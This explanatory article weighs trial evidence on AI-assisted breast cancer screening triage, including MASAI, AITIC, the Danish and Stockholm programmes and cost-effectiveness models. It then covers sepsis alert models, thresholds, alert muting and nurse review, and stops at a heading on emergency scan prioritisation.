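The EDITH trial should be large enough to detect a change in interval cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial launched in November and will enrol women over three years. In one of its groups, the AI checks cases after a single expert has read them, so some of the cancers it finds will be ones a second human reader would have caught. The number of cancers found per flag will therefore probably look better than Aberdeen's.

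## Do screening programmes that read high-risk cases twice do less harm?

The Aberdeen panels read AI-flagged cases in addition to double reading for everyone, and many programmes don't have enough radiologists to do this. The alternative is triage, in which one radiologist reads the mammograms with low AI scores and two read those with high scores. Triage requires far fewer readings, but a cancer with a low score is missed if the single reader overlooks it.

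The best evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, where triage increased the number of cancers found without changing the number of false-positive recalls. Whether the women were better off depends on how the extra cancers would have developed if undetected.

### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four Swedish screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading without AI or to reading with the AI system Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and reports results for the first 80,000 women. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

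Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, as is usual in that region. All readers saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images unmarked and could then see marks on suspicious areas. Readers could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. For scores above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false.

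Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew that it was likely. The design therefore deliberately relies on radiologists deferring to AI, which other researchers treat as a danger.

The table shows results by score in the AI group. The third row is the total for a score of 10 minus the fourth row.

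| AI score | Examinations | Readers | AI marks | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, outside the top 1% | 2,385 | 2 | Yes | 72 | 30 |
| 10, top 1% | 490 | 2 | Yes | 136 | 278 |

Among women with a score of 10, the radiologists recalled 416 and found cancer in half of them. Among women with lower scores, they recalled 440 and found 36 cancers, which is about 11 false positives for each cancer. About two-thirds of the false-positive recalls in the AI group involved women whose mammograms only one radiologist had read. Adding a second reader for high scores can't prevent these recalls. Some may have been unavoidable, because the radiologists recalled 114 of the 440 women for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump.

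The readers also overruled the software, as they were free to do. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%. Of those 189, 136 were found to have cancer.

Overall, the AI group had 617 false-positive recalls and the control group 614, in groups of almost equal size. The radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the control group, including those at consensus meetings (46,345 compared with 83,231). Second readings of the highest-scoring cases made up only 2,875 of the AI group's readings, about 6%. Almost all the reduction came from removing the second reader for the other cases.

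### Did interval cancers fall by 12%?

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported after two years of follow-up. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told Live Science (*A second set of eyes*) that this number is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

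| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Their ratio is 0.88, which gives the 12% figure. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

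MASAI was designed to test only whether triage was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. Because triage saves so much reading, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but narrowly. By the usual formula for confidence intervals, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20.

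At these rates, a far larger trial, with nearly 600,000 women in each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

Several news accounts nonetheless treated the reduction in interval cancers as established. Science Media Centre Spain wrote that AI-assisted screening had achieved it, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, referred to "significant decreases". ecancer went further in its headline, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

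The headline about aggressive cancers is based on the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer at stage T2 or above, which usually means a tumour larger than 20 mm (38 against 48), and fewer that were not the slow-growing luminal A type (43 against 59). These differences would matter if they were real, but Gommers and colleagues reported them only descriptively, and even the largest could be due to chance.

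The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but higher sensitivity doesn't by itself mean less harm. Interval cancers count as misses here, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if none of the extra cancers would ever have made a woman ill. The reported rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so the extra cancers found at screening account for more than two-thirds of the improvement.

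Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. The next screening round would have found some of these, and others may be overdiagnosed. Among the first 80,000 women, 60 cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group were in situ. The position paper presents it as reassuring that most of the additional cancers in the whole trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers is worthwhile if they would have grown, but small invasive cancers can also grow very slowly. If AI only found the cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screen than women in the control group.

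### A Spanish trial with low scores left unread

According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AITIC trial in Córdoba tested a bolder form of triage that treated low-risk examinations as normal without a human reading, while two radiologists read all the others with AI support. The trial ran from March 2022 to January 2024 and applied both this strategy and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women, so none of them had to rely on the software alone.

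With the AI strategy, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower and cancer detection was 15.2% higher, at 7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. Recalls were also 14.8% higher, at 5.5% instead of 4.8%, and failed the test of non-inferiority. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in recalls (9.0% to 20.6%) is entirely above zero, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto gives the correct recall rates but incorrectly reports that they passed the non-inferiority test.

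On these figures, the strategy found about 30 extra cancers and caused 190 extra false-positive recalls, or about six for each cancer. That is close to the ratio in ordinary double reading, so the PPV of recall hardly changed. A programme that considers finding one cancer worth 30 false-positive recalls would adopt the strategy, unless many of the extra cancers were harmless, though it might not be able to if its clinics are already full.

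The increases came almost entirely from women who had ordinary digital mammography. The others had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and combines them into images of thin slices.

| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancer detection | +1.6 per 1,000 | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |

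ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, gives the numbers of women on its page *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. In the mammography group, the strategy detected about 28 extra cancers and led to about 225 extra recalls, or about seven false recalls for each extra cancer. In the tomosynthesis group, it cut reading by two-thirds and changed little else.

Radiologists may have gained less from the AI's marks when they could already look through the breast slice by slice. The software's scores might also differ between the two kinds of image, as they do between mammography machines. If so, the same cut-off would be stricter for one group than for the other. Because the trial compared strategies rather than thresholds, its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

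A retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), suggests a similar reduction in reading. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less reading to do, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. AITIC's strategy probably also misses some cancers in the cases radiologists don't read, but in mammography it more than made up for them by finding additional cancers in the cases they did read.

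### Denmark and Stockholm

In November 2021, Denmark's Capital Region began using AI to triage routine screening mammograms, with one reader for those with low scores and two for the rest. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports 20% fewer recalls than in the period before. The position paper cites a study, apparently of the same deployment, that found 17% more cancers detected, 34% fewer readings and 32% fewer false positives.

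That is the best result for women without cancer in any of these programmes, but the evidence is weaker than MASAI's. A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes between them, such as in the readers' experience or in which women were due for screening. MASAI compared women screened in the same months and found no reduction in false positives.

ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which consensus meetings often dismissed the AI's flags, ran from April 2021 to June 2022 and tested AI as an independent reader. Lehnen and colleagues explain that the radiologists could not see the AI's result when they read each case. An AI flag alone sent a case to the consensus meeting, whereas in MASAI the readers could dismiss a flag without a meeting.

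One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). The Stockholm data therefore suggest that AI can replace a second human reader without lowering detection, as long as people still meet to discuss the cases it flags. However, each woman was discussed at only one meeting, so the comparison is valid only if the decision would have been the same without the missing reader's opinion.

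### Why did recalls rise in some places and fall in others?

Ciurescu and colleagues combined six studies that compared recalls with and without AI. The pooled ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.12, which suggests little change. But I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 90.9%. With results this inconsistent, the average is of little use for predicting what would happen in any particular programme, and the researchers rate their certainty about the average as very low.

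They suggest that recalls depend on where a programme sets the triage threshold and how it settles disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, not on the software. They did not test this formally, and six studies would hardly be enough to do so. As a rough check, the table compares the triage designs. It adds AITIC, which reported too late for the meta-analysis, and an earlier programme study from Córdoba. The shares for Denmark and AITIC are estimates from the reduction in readings.

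| Programme | Read by two people | Other examinations | Type of comparison | Recall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 7% | One reader | Randomised | 1.08 |
| Denmark | About a third | One reader | Before and after | 0.80 |
| AITIC | About 36% | Unread | Same women | 1.15 |
| Córdoba, earlier study | All | – | Before and after | 1.13 |

The earlier Córdoba study, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), added AI support from March 2021 and kept both readers. It is evidently the Spanish study in the meta-analysis. Two radiologists also read every case in PRAIM, which had a ratio of 0.97.

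Recalls do not rise or fall steadily with the share of examinations that two people read, as they should if the threshold for a second reader were the main cause of the differences. Denmark and AITIC had two people read a similar share of examinations, but recalls fell by 20% in Denmark and rose by 15% in AITIC.

The evidence for arbitration is better, though indirect. Consensus meetings recalled 4% of the women whom only the AI had flagged in Aberdeen, and 17% in Germany. A difference that large could easily turn a fall in recalls into a rise. A similar difference might also explain why MASAI and AITIC had different results with the same version of Transpara. But the two programmes differed in other ways too. Without AI, Swedish radiologists recalled 2.0% of women and Spanish radiologists 4.8%, so the Spanish readers may have been more willing to act on the AI's marks.

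The way a study makes its comparison may affect its results as much as any reading rule does. The two largest falls in the meta-analysis, in Denmark and in an American tomosynthesis practice, both came from comparing one period with another. Similarly, the pooled increase in detection was 22% in the five non-randomised studies but 13% in the three randomised or paired trials, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. Ciurescu and colleagues suspect that the less rigorous studies look more impressive because of confounding, where something other than AI caused part of the difference.

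### What does the second reader add?

In MASAI, women with a score of 10 had two readers, as did every woman in the control group, so the extra cancers found at that score can't have come from adding a reader. Unlike the control group's readers, theirs knew the score, saw marks on the images and had instructions to recall women in the top 1%. The extra cancers must have come from that information and those instructions, unless the groups differed by chance.

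Nobody knows how many of those cancers the radiologists would still have found with only one reader. No trial in the meta-analysis, which covers studies published up to the end of 2025, randomly assigned AI-flagged cases to one reader or two. MASAI, the only randomised trial included, gave two readers to every case with a score of 10. AITIC also gave two readers to every case it did not dismiss.

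A rough estimate is possible. Lång and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for every 2,300 second readings. Suppose that these cancers are spread across the AI scores in the same way as the cancers MASAI found. The second reader would then find one extra cancer for about every:

- 190 examinations with a score of 10
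- 2,900 with a score of 8 or 9
- 70,000 with a score of 1 to 7

This is why it is attractive to have the second reader concentrate on mammograms with high scores. The figure of 190 is probably too optimistic, though, because a radiologist who can see the AI's marks should miss fewer cancers, leaving fewer for a colleague to find. Cancers that one reader misses may also tend to have lower scores than average. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in the meta-analysis, supports the idea that the marks help without a second reader. One person read each mammogram in that study, and AI support raised detection by 13.8% without a significant change in recalls.

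The effects of double reading in MASAI also depend on the thresholds. Mammograms with a score of 10 got a second reader, and readers saw the software's marks from a score of 8, so moving either cut-off would change which women got which kind of help. The researchers can't yet compare women with the same score in the two groups because they did not run the software on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they have arranged to store the images for later analysis. Scoring the control group now would show how much the AI information added among women with a score of 10. It would also show how much the programme lost by removing the second reader from the rest, although the single readers' knowledge of the score would affect that comparison.

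A randomised trial of the second reader itself would have to be very large. On the estimate above, a second reader would raise detection among women with a score of 10 from about 67 to 72 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 37,000 such women in each group, and a programme would have to screen about a million women to find them.

It would be much cheaper to have two readers assess every flagged case and each record an opinion without seeing the other's. The programme could then count the extra cancers detected and extra false-positive recalls due to the second reader. In MASAI, however, the second reader saw the first reader's assessment.

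### Is triage worth the money?

Economists usually measure health benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) modelled the policy at Linköping University Hospital, where two readers examine each case with a score of 8 to 10. Compared with double reading for everyone, the modelled programme saved €59,320 and gained 10.8 QALYs over the lifetimes of 1,000 women.

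Nearly all the saving came from treating fewer advanced cancers. The AI licence cost €20,840, slightly more than the €20,703 that triage saved on reading. To estimate the saving on treatment, the researchers assumed that each extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer, which roughly halved the number of interval cancers in their model. MASAI's later results don't support this assumption. Screening found about 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, and even that reduction could be due to chance. If the treatment savings per extra cancer shrank in proportion, they would fall to about a seventh, or to zero if interval cancers did not fall at all. However, the model leaves out a possible saving, because a cancer found one screening round early may also be cheaper to treat.

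In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) used ScreenTrustCAD's results to model the British programme. They compared different numbers of human readers but did not include triage.

| Compared with two readers | Change in cost per woman | QALYs gained per woman |
|---|---|---|
| One reader and AI | −£31 | 0.00019 |
| Two readers and AI | +£73 | 0.00023 |
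| AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 |

Adding AI to two human readers cost £317,423 per QALY, far above the £20,000 that the researchers use as the British limit. Keeping the second reader once AI was in place looks even more expensive, at over £2 million per QALY, because it cost £104 more per woman than one reader with AI and gained about 0.00004 QALYs. This is a reason not to have a second person read every mammogram, but it doesn't rule out a second reading for the few with the highest scores.

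The health gains are tiny in every row. A gain of 0.00019 QALYs is less than two hours of full health per woman. The Swedish model's figure is more than 50 times as high, probably in large part because of its assumption about interval cancers. AI alone could improve or worsen health, so its lead in the model comes from the money saved on readers.

An American model gave a less favourable result. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) covers tomosynthesis every two years from age 40 to 74. For every 1,000 women, AI prevented 49 false positives and gained 3.09 QALYs but raised costs by $936,430, or about $303,000 per QALY. Part of the increase came from treating more non-invasive cancers, many of which would never have done harm.

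None of these models compared the cost of one reader with that of two for flagged cases, but their figures allow a rough calculation. A reading costs €2.70 in the Swedish model, so at 190 readings per cancer, a second reader for scores of 10 would cost about €500 per extra cancer, compared with about €6,000 for double reading everyone. At the British model's £25.11 per reading, the figures would be about £4,800 and £57,000. Both estimates leave out the cost of false-positive recalls. Even if the second reader found only half as many cancers as estimated, reading the highest scores twice would be several times cheaper per cancer than reading everything twice.

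### Trials that could settle more of this

Ciurescu and colleagues identified six evaluations that have enrolled women but not yet reported, including randomised trials in Norway (150,000 women), the United States (400,000) and Czechia (8,000). The Czech trial will be too small to count interval cancers usefully, because at the Swedish rate each half would have about seven.

Norway's trial uses a second reader at a lower score than MASAI did, and sends the highest-scoring cases to a consensus meeting instead of asking the readers to recall the woman. It will show whether MASAI's results hold under different rules. If they don't, the cause could be the threshold, the arbitration or the country. With about 75,000 women in each group and a rate of interval cancers similar to MASAI's, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a one-third reduction in those cancers, but not a 12% reduction.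 The American trial will probably provide more evidence about AI support than about second readers, since one radiologist normally reads each mammogram in the US.

Britain's EDITH trial comes closest to isolating the effect of a second reader, because one group gets one expert's reading followed by an AI check and another gets AI triage. Comparing them should show whether a high score is better used to call in a second reader or to prompt a check after the first reading, though the groups will also differ in when the experts see the AI's result. If EDITH divides its 660,000 women equally between its three groups, and about three per 1,000 develop interval cancers, it could detect a reduction of around 15% in these cancers.

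Ciurescu and colleagues propose a further trial in several countries, all using the same software version, centrally chosen threshold and arbitration rules. This would show whether results carry over from one health system to another. It would not identify the best threshold or arbitration rule, because the trial would not vary either.

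## What can be done where no second reader is available?

A screening programme can send a mammogram to a second radiologist because the result can wait a few days. Sepsis and blood clots in the lungs need treatment within hours, and whoever receives the alert is often the only person free to judge it. Hospitals therefore limit false alarms by raising the threshold, silencing repeat alerts, or having a nurse check the patient before anyone calls a doctor.

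### A new score every 15 minutes

A sepsis model recalculates a patient's score throughout the hospital stay as new blood results and vital signs arrive, while a mammogram is scored once. The Epic Sepsis Model, the best-known American product, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert usually interrupts a nurse or doctor who is doing something else, and the same patient can trigger it repeatedly. Frequent scoring also has an advantage, because a patient whose score is too low now will get another in 15 minutes, whereas a woman whose cancer is missed may wait years for her next mammogram.

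When a model scores each patient repeatedly, its sensitivity and PPV depend on whether they are calculated per patient or per prediction. Suppose a model scores a patient every 15 minutes for two days, until the patient develops sepsis. Ten of the 192 scores are above the alert threshold, but only two of those ten come in the last 12 hours. A per-patient calculation counts this as a success because the patient was flagged before developing sepsis. Now suppose each prediction is counted separately, and an alert is true only if sepsis follows within 12 hours. Two of the ten alerts are then true, for a PPV of 20%, and only two of the 48 scores in the last 12 hours triggered an alert, for a sensitivity of 4%.

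The count per patient suits a decision made once, such as adding someone to a watch list. The count per prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score sets off an alert.

### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of the hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model caught sepsis that a clinician had missed in only 7% of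 the patients who had it.

Part of the dispute with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which give little indication of when the illness began.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults in which the model had an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites what is evidently the same study and reports an AUROC of only 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions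 made before treatment began. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. The median lead time was zero minutes, so a typical alert arrived just as the patient met the criteria for sepsis. This result also depends on the way of counting, since about 31% of the patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in the visit, four times the six-hour PPV.

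### Four health systems test the newer version

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses a different kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of visits. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold that flagged 60% of sepsis patients before onset, then applied it to individual predictions.

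| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sensitivity per prediction, next 12 hours | 22% | 41% | 42% | 36% |
| PPV per prediction, next 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| High scores for each true one, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead time before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

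The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV per visit was 7% to 14%. The new version also depended less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

In Michigan, the new version would have flagged about 19% of patients and caught 60% of sepsis cases, whereas the old one flagged 18% and caught 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The 60% is also too high, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity there falls to 42%.

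The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was more than twice as high at Emory as in Michigan, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Wong and colleagues think the model works better on patients who arrive with an infection than on those who develop sepsis after days in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan.

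Another 2026 validation shows how much better a model can look when results are counted per patient rather than per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the newer version silently on 31,951 hospital visits in and around Boston, without local tuning. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5% per patient but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

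Part of that fall comes from unequal chances of a false alarm. In the count per patient, the researchers used the highest score from the whole visit for people without sepsis. Half of these people left within five hours, so they had few chances to reach a high score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested other models on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin and found that unequal observation times can also lower the AUROC. Matching the observation times of patients with and without sepsis raised the AUROC based on each patient's highest score. A published AUROC for a sepsis model therefore means little without a description of the counting method.

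*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external tests of several Epic models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that the four-system study had since validated the current sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients.

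The reply's point about the AUROC is fair, but the study it cites also found a low PPV and a heavy alert burden, and local tuning did not reliably fix either. The tuned model in Michigan had a PPV of 13% per visit, slightly below the 14.5% that Tuttle and colleagues got without tuning.

### Why a higher threshold cannot rescue a weak model

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to cut false alerts, but it helps much less when the model is poor at separating patients who have the condition from those who don't. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the scores of patients with and without it follow bell curves of the same width. The table compares a model with an AUROC of 0.63, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan, with one that has an AUROC of 0.90.

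| Sepsis patients flagged | False alerts, AUROC 0.63 | PPV, AUROC 0.63 | False alerts, AUROC 0.90 | PPV, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (60%) | 385 | 10% | 55 | 43% |
| 21 (30%) | 149 | 12% | 9 | 70% |
| 7 (10%) | 37 | 16% | 1 | 88% |

With the weaker model, raising the threshold until it misses nine in ten sepsis patients improves the PPV only from 10% to 16%. The reason is that the odds that an alert is true are:

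odds = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

At 7% prevalence, a PPV of 50% requires the second bracket to be about 13. The weaker model's value rises only from 1.4 in the first row to 2.5 in the last. It would reach 13 at a threshold that fewer than one sepsis patient in a million would pass.

Raising the threshold can improve PPV less with real scores than bell curves would suggest. Dutta and colleagues ran the newer Epic version silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.89, but the PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold, however high. The model had a positive net benefit only for clinicians who would tolerate many false alarms. This problem is not unique to Epic. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that another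 system, Sepsis Watch, had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 at four sites, but the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all sensitivities, was only 0.18 to 0.25.

A higher threshold also delays the alerts that remain, because a worsening patient takes longer to reach it. TechTarget describes a study of five hospitals in which the first version of Epic's sepsis model was more accurate than simple bedside scores at high thresholds but less timely. Epic responded that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that a lower one would give earlier alerts (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is true, but a lower threshold also brings back the false alarms.

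### Muting repeat alerts

If a patient is scored every 15 minutes and each score above the threshold sets off an alert, staff get 40 alerts about that patient when the score stays high for ten hours. A rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one would cut them to two. Such rules aim to prevent alert fatigue, in which staff respond less to alerts because most of them are false.

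In *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, an older system raised 1,224 alerts about 795 patients over three months, with up to six for one patient. Allowing only one alert per patient would have cut the total by 35% and still flagged the same people. The reduction should be larger on wards, where patients stay longer and the software scores them many more times.

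Muting alerts reduces their number but doesn't change which patients get flagged. When Wong and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours at their four health systems, the number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV remained low.

Muting can also hide an important warning. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then suppresses the alert closer to onset. The drop probably overstates the harm, because the calculation appears to count every silenced hour as a missed warning, even though a nurse alerted at noon may still be watching the patient at six. But if the nurse dismissed the noon alert, the patient has lost a warning. A safer rule might let a new alert through when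 the score rises well above its earlier level.

### Waiting for the score to persist

A hospital can also require the score to stay above the threshold for several readings before sending an alert. This prevents alerts from brief spikes, such as those caused by a faulty blood pressure measurement. None of these three validations of the newer Epic model measured the effect of such a rule, but the four-system results suggest it would be modest.

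In Michigan, about 4% of predictions for patients not about to develop sepsis were above the threshold, and the typical patient had 93 predictions. The model flagged only about 17% of the patients without sepsis, but it would have flagged almost all of them if high scores occurred independently. High scores therefore cluster in the same patients, probably those with long-lasting abnormal results, and waiting another half hour would not remove most of these scores.

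Waiting also shortens the warning time. At Emory, a quarter of the correct warnings came 42 minutes or less before sepsis began. A rule that required an hour of high scores would have delayed all of those until after it had begun.

### Sending alerts to a nurse or a central team

Having a nurse check the alert first is the closest substitute for a second reader, because it adds a human judgement before the patient gets antibiotics or the doctor is interrupted. The nurse can also examine the patient, which a radiologist rereading a mammogram cannot do.

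Checking flagged patients may be manageable if one team covers several hospitals. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested best balanced sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 9 out of 100, where it flagged 21.2% of visits and caught 82.4% of sepsis cases. That is about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom 29 would develop sepsis. If each patient's record took five minutes to check, the checks would take about 21 hours a day, or one nurse on duty around the clock. Repeat alerts and bedside visits would add to the workload, and each sepsis patient the nurse wrongly dismissed would lower the sensitivity.

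*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) measured a version of this at two children's emergency departments. An alert went to the nurse, and staff then held a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting to decide whether to treat. The study compared 741 children with sepsis from before the change to 1,114 from after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
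| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Mean time to first fluids | – | 16.7 minutes shorter |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 of 741 (6.1%) | 52 of 1,114 (4.7%) |

Only the improvement in fluids was clearly larger than chance would explain. The antibiotic result was borderline (P = 0.05), and the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. The share of visits in which doctors diagnosed sepsis also rose afterwards, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If some of the extra cases were mild, they would have lowered the death rate even without better care.

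Two studies in adults report larger effects but have similar weaknesses. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another alert system, TREWS, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But response times were not randomised, and a fast response may reflect a well-staffed ward or a patient whose illness was easy to recognise.

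The other study, which Dutta and colleagues cite, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first Epic version. It compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes, so greater awareness of sepsis could have added milder cases to the later group. The evidence that alerts speed up treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence that they save lives. None of these studies separates the effect of the nurse or the huddle from that of the software.

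### How false flags delay other patients' scans

In emergency radiology, software usually changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans. The radiologist would read a falsely flagged scan anyway, so the main harm is that other patients wait longer.

Suppose six scans, from patients A to F, are waiting for one radiologist, who takes ten minutes to read each one. The scans arrived in alphabetical order, and only patient E has a blood clot in the lungs. The table shows how many minutes pass before each report is ready.

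| Scan | No AI | AI flags E only | AI flags B, C and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E (clot) | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A correct flag on its own saves patient E 40 minutes. Adding two false flags cuts that saving to 20 minutes and makes patient A wait 40 minutes instead of 20. The total waiting time is 210 minutes in every column, because changing the order doesn't make the radiologist read faster. If the AI flagged all six scans, the order would be the same as without it.

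The delay could be dangerous for A if A has a clot the software missed or another emergency it was not designed to detect. The same arithmetic applies to alerts for bleeding on brain scans.

### When triage saves time

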